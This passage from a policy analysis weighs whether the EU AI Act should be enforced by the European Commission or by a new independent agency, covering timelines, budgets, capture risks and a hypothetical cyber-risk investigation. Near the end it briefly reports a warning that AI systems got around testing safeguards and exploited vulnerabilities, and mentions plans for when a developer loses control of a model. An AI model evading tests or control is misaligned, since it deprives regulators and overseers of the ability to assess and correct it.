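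The American Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests giving the enforcement units their own budget as well. The European Commission could promise to publish the reasons when the College rejects or postpones a decision that investigators propose. But a later Commission could reverse all of this as easily as the present one introduced it, so the reform would be useful but not a very credible commitment.

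Some internal reforms would tie enforcement more closely to industrial policy. In *Creating the Space for Competitive and Resilient Digital Europe*, Ryan, Kartte and Kuzev propose a taskforce of chief enforcement officers from across the Commission, who would use the EU's digital laws together. The taskforce would need no new legislation, and its stated aim is to clear space in the market for European companies by enforcing the law against "giant non-EU technology firms". Better coordination might well end some unjustified delays, but a taskforce with that aim would be under pressure to treat foreign companies more strictly than European ones, which is also enforcement bias.

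Other proposals concern information rather than independence. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public classification of the decisions that developers make about safety, such as when to stop testing. Developers could decide as they wished, but the AI Office and the public would see their decisions. This would make it easier to notice if the Office accepted from one company what it had refused from another.

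### Positions in the autumn of 2026

Most demands that politicians and campaigners made between October and early December 2026 would leave enforcement with the Commission. Benifei, who had proposed an independent body in 2022, now asked the Commission to guarantee the existing Office "operational independence", political support and technical staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission's spokesman said in the same article that the rules were "fully fit for purpose".

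Martino Lena reports that Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would learn about problems sooner than officials who send questions from Brussels. But officials who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to share the company's views, and the plan would not change who decides on fines.

In November several research and campaign groups, two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's heads of government. They asked for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market, and for more capacity to check developers' claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These demands concern how the Commission uses its powers, not whether it should have them. On 12 November Parliament voted for a resolution proposing an "AI observatory", a small unit within its administration that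 would help its committees study the effects of AI laws (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The observatory could document weak enforcement but would have no authority over companies.

The Commission has been asking for more enforcement powers for itself. In November it proposed to investigate large cross-border consumer cases directly and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* reported. It was therefore probably not preparing to hand digital enforcement to an agency.

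The member states' views are less clear. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in autumn 2025, and in December the Council called for stronger governance at EU level. Zenner and Koomen nevertheless expect resistance from Ireland, which hosts most of the large American platforms, and from Germany, where regional governments guard their powers. Their evidence for both comes from the 2021 debate on the DSA, so it may be out of date. Bertuzzi also reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that member states have been unwilling to pay for a costly new body.

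### One investigation under two structures

Suppose an American developer sells a small but very capable model in Europe, and thousands of businesses have built products on it. Training the model took slightly less computing power than the threshold for systemic risk. The company is also negotiating to rent a large part of a planned gigafactory. A researcher then shows that the model helps with cyberattacks far more than the company had acknowledged. The table shows how the case would be handled under the present structure and under the DEA.

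| Step | Who decides today | How industrial goals could enter today | What would change with the DEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate the model as posing systemic risk | the Commission | designation could upset a future gigafactory customer | nothing, because the Commission would still decide |
| Request documents | the AI Office | its director could wait until the company had signed the contract | the DEA could ask at once |
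| Test the model | the AI Office | its leaders could assign too few staff | the DEA would assign its own staff, within its budget |
| Open proceedings | the Commission | senior officials could prefer informal talks | the DEA would decide, under a deadline |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | the Commission | this would disrupt businesses and set back AI adoption | the DEA's board would decide, without an adoption target to meet |
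| Impose a fine | the College | commissioners could delay the fine or reduce it | the board would decide, and the Commission's representative could speak but not vote |
| Hear an appeal | the Court of Justice | hardly at all | a board of appeal would hear the case before the courts |

Industrial goals could influence six of the seven steps today. The DEA would prevent this at most of them, but designation comes first and affects every later step. If the Commission did not designate the model, the developer would have no duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The DEA could then check the documentation and the copyright policy, but could do little about cyberattacks. The DEA would make a much bigger difference for a model above the threshold, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk and the Commission would have to accept the developer's arguments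 before exempting it.

Fines could realistically be delayed. Bertuzzi recalls media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied to postpone a penalty against Google because he feared for the EU's trade truce with the United States. Under the DEA, a commissioner with the same worry could contact the chair but could not suspend the case. However, if the Court required the Commission to endorse decisions that involve wide discretion, the College would still have a say on Article 55 cases.

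National interests could also influence the DEA, because its supervisory teams would include officials on loan from national authorities, as AMLA's do. A French official working on a case against Mistral, for example, might favour the company if they expected to return to a ministry or authority in Paris. The DEA could reduce this risk by keeping officials off cases against companies from their own country, but its teams would then lose some of the people who know those companies best.

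### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2028 to assess whether the AI Office's powers and resources are sufficient. By August 2029 the Commission must also review the enforcement structure and consider whether the EU needs an agency to correct any shortcomings. Both times it will judge its own work, and in 2029 it will also advise on whether to give up some of its power. Parliament and the Council can disagree with its conclusions but cannot normally amend the Act unless the Commission proposes it.

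Both reviews will come after the EU's next long-term budget starts in January 2028. Zenner and Koomen therefore want governments to agree on the DEA during the present budget negotiations, so that the money is available when the reviews appear. Koomen told Bertuzzi that if the EU missed this chance, the next would come in seven years. This overstates the deadline, because the EU created AMLA in 2024, in the middle of a budget period. Zenner and Koomen also hope to get the DEA into the Commission's budget proposals, but the Commission presented its main proposal in July 2025, more than a year before their paper. Supporters would now have to persuade Parliament and the governments to add the agency during the negotiations.

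Waiting for the 2029 review would nevertheless mean a long delay. AMLA will have taken about seven years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to full operation. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in August 2029 would be ready in 2036. If lawmakers worked as fast as they did on the AI Omnibus and the set-up took three years, it could be ready in the spring of 2033. Even a proposal in August 2029 is uncertain, because the review is due two months after the European elections of June 2029. The outgoing Commission would write the report, and its successor would decide whether to propose an agency.

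## The case for leaving enforcement with the Commission

The Commission will enforce the AI Act for several more years, whatever lawmakers decide about an independent agency. There are serious reasons to leave it in charge for longer. Some are objections to an independent agency at any time, while others are only reasons to wait until the law has settled.

### Who defends the present arrangement

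It is hard to find named officials who publicly explain why the Commission itself should enforce the AI Act. Officials mostly deny that it gives in to pressure. In June 2025 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU would not change how it implements its laws to suit outside requests, Agence Europe reported. That September, Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the DSA and the DMA, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation*. Both statements concern the laws on platforms, and neither explains why an agency would do worse. The Commission's claim that trust helps innovation supports the rules but doesn't address who should enforce them.

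Mario Mariniello, who otherwise supports independent enforcement, makes the most developed case for leaving AI enforcement with the Commission. In a March 2026 policy brief for Bruegel, he concluded that enforcement of the AI Act should stay there for now. Zenner and Koomen attribute another argument to unnamed "Commission insiders", who stress the benefits of keeping implementation and enforcement together. Most of the other arguments come from research on agencies in general, or from critics who anticipate objections to their own plans.

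Governments rarely defend the arrangement in public either. Bertuzzi describes national governments as reluctant to give up regulatory powers, but that is a wish to protect their own role. Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants a central EU authority to oversee AI, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. The Commission had just criticised Estonia for being late with its national supervision, so she had a practical reason to prefer a central authority. Her proposal could mean either a new agency or a larger role for the Commission.

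### Influence over new laws

Officials who investigate companies often help the Commission write new laws. Mariniello, drawing on earlier work with the competition scholar William Kovacic, warns that a separate agency may lose this influence, which matters because a new law can change a market more than any single case. If the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was too narrow, the AI Office could start preparing an amendment itself, whereas a separate agency could only recommend one.

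This objection applies to any agency, but agencies can still influence the rules in their field. The EU's financial supervisors have a large say in the technical standards for theirs. Zenner and Koomen propose that their Digital Enforcement Agency publish yearly enforcement priorities and assessments of emerging risks, as ESMA does. Novelli and colleagues cite research finding that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their parent. Such ties would preserve some influence over legislation but could also make the agency less independent.

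Being close to the people who draft the law can also weaken enforcement. DG CONNECT enforces the AI Act and was responsible for the proposal to lighten it. Officials may hesitate to apply a duty strictly while their colleagues are preparing to soften it.

### Cooperation under one roof

The insiders' argument is strongest where one team's knowledge helps another. An official who works with developers every week may notice a danger that an outside inspector would miss. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement, its innovation work and recent developments in AI capabilities and incidents.

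Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams for the DMA and the DSA have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, despite being in the same department. They give no details, so it is hard to judge how serious the difficulty was. Uuk summarises Böswald's advice that the AI Office and the DSA team should connect their risk assessments, which suggests a similar weakness. But poor coordination within one department does not show that two institutions would coordinate better.

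An agency's design would determine how much cooperation it disrupts. The Digital Enforcement Agency would keep the people who enforce the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA together, but separate them from the officials who write policy and promote AI. Mariniello's agency for the DSA alone would put the enforcers of the DSA and the AI Act in different institutions. For critics of the Commission's double role, the purpose of the reform is to reduce contact between enforcement and promotion.

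### Political weight

Very large companies and their governments may take the Commission more seriously than they would an agency. The Commission negotiates trade for 27 countries. Under a 2023 EU law, it can also respond with tariffs and other restrictions once the Council has found that another country is using economic coercion. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) cites the fines on Apple and Meta as evidence that the Commission is willing to impose consequences.

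Access to models can also depend on diplomacy. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an unnamed EU official accepted that the same problem could arise again. If American law stops a developer from granting access, an agency could fine the developer but could not negotiate with the American government.

However, the Commission would keep its trade powers if enforcement moved elsewhere, and could use them to defend an agency's decisions. It could no longer offer leniency in return for a better trade deal, but in September 2025 Mariniello argued for Bruegel that giving up this option would strengthen the EU's position. He recalled that in 2012 the Commission had yielded to trade threats over a plan to make airlines pay for emissions on flights to and from countries outside the EU. The Apple and Meta fines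 support the view that the Commission is strong enough to act, but Zenner and Koomen say it delayed them after American tariff threats, which suggests that pressure slows it down.

Von der Leyen has proposed talks with the main frontier developers about pacing the growth of the technology. A Commission president can probably get their chief executives to attend, while the head of an agency might not. But a fine during the talks could disrupt them, which would give the Commission one more reason to hold back on enforcement.

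### Accountability

Parliament can question the commissioner responsible for enforcement and press for action. In January 2025 members urged Virkkunen to act against the social network X. Kroet reported that she promised to advance the cases and planned to increase the staff working on the DSA to 200. That December the Commission fined X €120 million. This does not prove that Parliament caused the fine, but such pressure makes it harder for a commissioner to neglect a case. Virkkunen also reports to Parliament's internal market committee in a yearly "structured dialogue". In the April 2025 session she covered enforcement and plans to make Europe more competitive, according to IEU Monitoring (2025).

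Zenner and Koomen's plan would also make an agency answer for its work. Its chair would attend compulsory hearings in Parliament, and an independent board would publish regular assessments of its enforcement. They concede that these measures would not fully resolve the tension between the agency's strong powers and its distance from elected politicians. They also cite the legal scholar Marta Simoncini, who argues that the courts have let EU agencies gain power without a proper democratic choice.

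Distance from politics can also be an advantage. Mariniello cites the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole to support the view that officials who do not answer to voters are more likely to take decisions that benefit society but hurt particular groups. Withdrawing a dangerous model that thousands of businesses depend on would be such a decision. He also cites research on agencies as "lightning rods", which take the blame for unpopular choices and so protect elected politicians. That may help enforcement, but it makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

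Accountability is a strong argument for letting politicians decide how much systemic risk society should accept, since that choice involves values as well as evidence. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide whether a particular company has broken the law. Zenner and Koomen divide the work roughly this way, although judging safety measures under Article 55 involves both questions.

### Capture and political appointments

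Independence from the Commission does not protect an agency from the influence of the companies it supervises. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of the large American platforms, and EU law requires it to be completely independent. Zenner and Koomen cite a calculation by noyb that the Irish regulator dismissed 99.93 per cent of complaints without a substantive decision, and they note that Ireland chose a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner in 2025. The complaint figure comes from a campaign group and dates from 2021, but Ireland is still evidence against expecting legal independence to produce strict enforcement.

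The record elsewhere in Europe is uneven too. Zenner and Koomen cite 2024 figures showing that data protection authorities imposed 416 fines in Germany, 281 in Spain and 140 in Italy, but fewer than ten in each of a dozen other countries. These counts don't adjust for the size of the country or of the fines. Even so, they suggest that enforcement can differ greatly under the same guarantee of independence.

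Governments and the Commission can also fight over who leads an agency. Zenner and Koomen cite Romania's attempt to block the nomination of its own citizen as the first European chief prosecutor, and the Commission's alleged attempt to install one of its own people as European Data Protection Supervisor. But they also cite the disputed promotion of Martin Selmayr to the top of the Commission's civil service in 2018, so leaving enforcement inside the Commission does not avoid political appointments.

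Zenner and Koomen would require the agency's chair to have spent at least six years in a related national leadership post. This would exclude most career politicians but favour the heads of national regulators, few of whom know frontier models well. Zenner and Koomen also propose a standing register where outside experts must disclose past and present commercial ties to the companies the agency supervises.

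These risks are good reasons to design an agency carefully, but they don't favour the Commission much, because companies lobby it as well. In 2025 the five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with it.

### An unsettled law

Mariniello argues only for waiting before moving enforcement of the AI Act away from the Commission. In September 2025 he thought that outside pressure on the Commission outweighed any disadvantage of moving enforcement of the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. By March 2026 he had changed his mind about the AI Act. He pointed out that the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and that in November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before all of it applied.

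He reasoned that while the law is changing this quickly, the Commission needs officials with technical and enforcement experience to help draft the changes. He judged that losing them would probably do more harm than independence would do good, but expected that delegation might become desirable once the law was more stable. He did not measure the harm or the benefit. A newsletter from Bruegel gives legal hurdles as a second reason, although his policy brief describes the legal risk as lower for the AI Act than for the DMA.

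The shortage of experts strengthens his argument. If half of the 36 people Stan counted in the model evaluation unit moved to an agency and half stayed to advise on legislation, each institution would have 18, which is very few for judging the work of several frontier developers.

However, his evidence applies less well to the rules for frontier developers than to the rest of the Act. An independent agency would enforce the duties of frontier developers, and the AI Omnibus left those duties almost unchanged.

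These duties may still change. Four members of Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected while companies research and test models. The Commission rejects this, but its broad review of digital laws, planned for early 2027, could reopen the question. New model capabilities could also force lawmakers to act sooner than they intend.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years by the 2028–2034 budget period. Two years is not a convincing measure of stability, because the Act had been in force for just under two years when the Omnibus changed it. A better measure would be whether investigators could apply the existing duties to several new generations of models without amendments.

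In autumn 2026 Axel Voss, Zenner's employer, called the Commission's working methods unsuited to fast-changing developments. If he is right, keeping enforcement experts close to the people who draft the law has done less to help the Commission adapt than Mariniello assumes.

### When an agency could be ready

Another argument for leaving enforcement with the Commission for now is that dangerous models already exist, and a new agency would first have to hire staff, find offices and write its procedures. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, from the President of Finland, warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Commission sent its first requests for information less than a month after it gained the power to fine developers.

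If Parliament and the Council adopted a founding law for an AI agency in mid-2028, and setting it up took about four years, as Bruegel expects for the anti-money-laundering agency AMLA, the AI agency would be fully working in mid-2032. That is almost six years after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Adopting a law by mid-2028 would itself require unusual speed. AMLA's founding law took about three years from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the Commission would have had to propose the AI agency in mid-2025. The table compares possible routes. Its fast case is the eight months the AI Omnibus took. The three-year set-up period is the lower end of Mariniello's estimate for a DSA agency.

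| Route | Proposal | Founding law | Fully working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast law, four-year set-up | autumn 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2032 |
| Fast law, three-year set-up | autumn 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2031 |
| AMLA's pace throughout | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | mid-2034 |
| Proposal after the 2029 review, fast law, three-year set-up | August 2029 | spring 2030 | spring 2033 |

Zenner and Koomen propose converting the executive agency HaDEA, which might save some time. But HaDEA has no team for testing frontier models, and recruiting one may be the slowest step.

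The long set-up also affects Mariniello's argument. Lawmakers who want to know whether the law is stable enough have to consider the year when the agency will start work, as well as the year when they vote. Let *b* be the yearly harm from enforcement bias at the Commission, and *e* the yearly harm from separating enforcers from the people who draft the law. The agency is the better choice in years when

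e < b.

Suppose *e* is 10 in 2026 and falls by 1 a year as the law settles, while *b* stays at 4. The two are equal in 2032. To have the agency ready by then, lawmakers would have to adopt its founding law in 2028, when *e* is still 8, twice *b*. If they waited until the law had settled, they would start four years too late.

The numbers are invented, and new kinds of AI could make *e* rise again. Lawmakers would also have to define the agency's powers in 2028, before they knew which models it would supervise. They could reduce this problem by giving the agency its tasks in stages and requiring a review before it could impose fines.

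### What would have to happen before 2032

The danger AI poses before a new agency could start work is a reason to strengthen the Commission's enforcement, whether or not the EU creates one. None of the main proposals would suspend enforcement while an agency is being set up, but a badly planned transfer could slow it down.

An agency could not fully make up for cases the Commission neglected. If a breach ended in December 2026 and nobody investigated, the five-year limit for imposing a fine would expire in December 2031, half a year before an agency founded in mid-2028 was fully working. The founding law would also have to settle who finishes cases the Commission has already opened, or developers could challenge the handover in court.

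The AI Office would need more experts in the meantime, and many of them could later transfer to the agency. But the Commission may be reluctant to build up a team it expects to lose. Staff may also leave rather than relocate. When the EU created the European Chemicals Agency, experts from the Commission's research service had to move to Finland. An agency in Brussels, where HaDEA already has its offices, would probably keep more of the AI Office's experts.

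The EU could improve its ability to test models without first taking the power to fine away from the Commission. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that, before EU leaders met to discuss AI in November 2026, Finland and Estonia asked for a plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary proposed national contact points for when a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. These evaluators could advise the Commission now and later join an agency. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027. They could decide on such measures then.

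In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) suggest that the cooperation forum they want in 2027 could prepare the transfer of enforcement away from the Commission. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has offered to provide the secretariat. The forum could develop common methods for assessing risks, but it could not make the Commission open a case.

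Separating the enforcement units within the Commission and publishing the reasons for rejecting or postponing decisions would do more to limit the role conflict before 2032 than creating an agency. If the Commission made both changes in 2027, it would have about two years of experience by the 2029 review. Lawmakers could then judge whether the Commission's leadership was still holding up investigators' proposals, and whether an agency was worth another three or four years of preparation.
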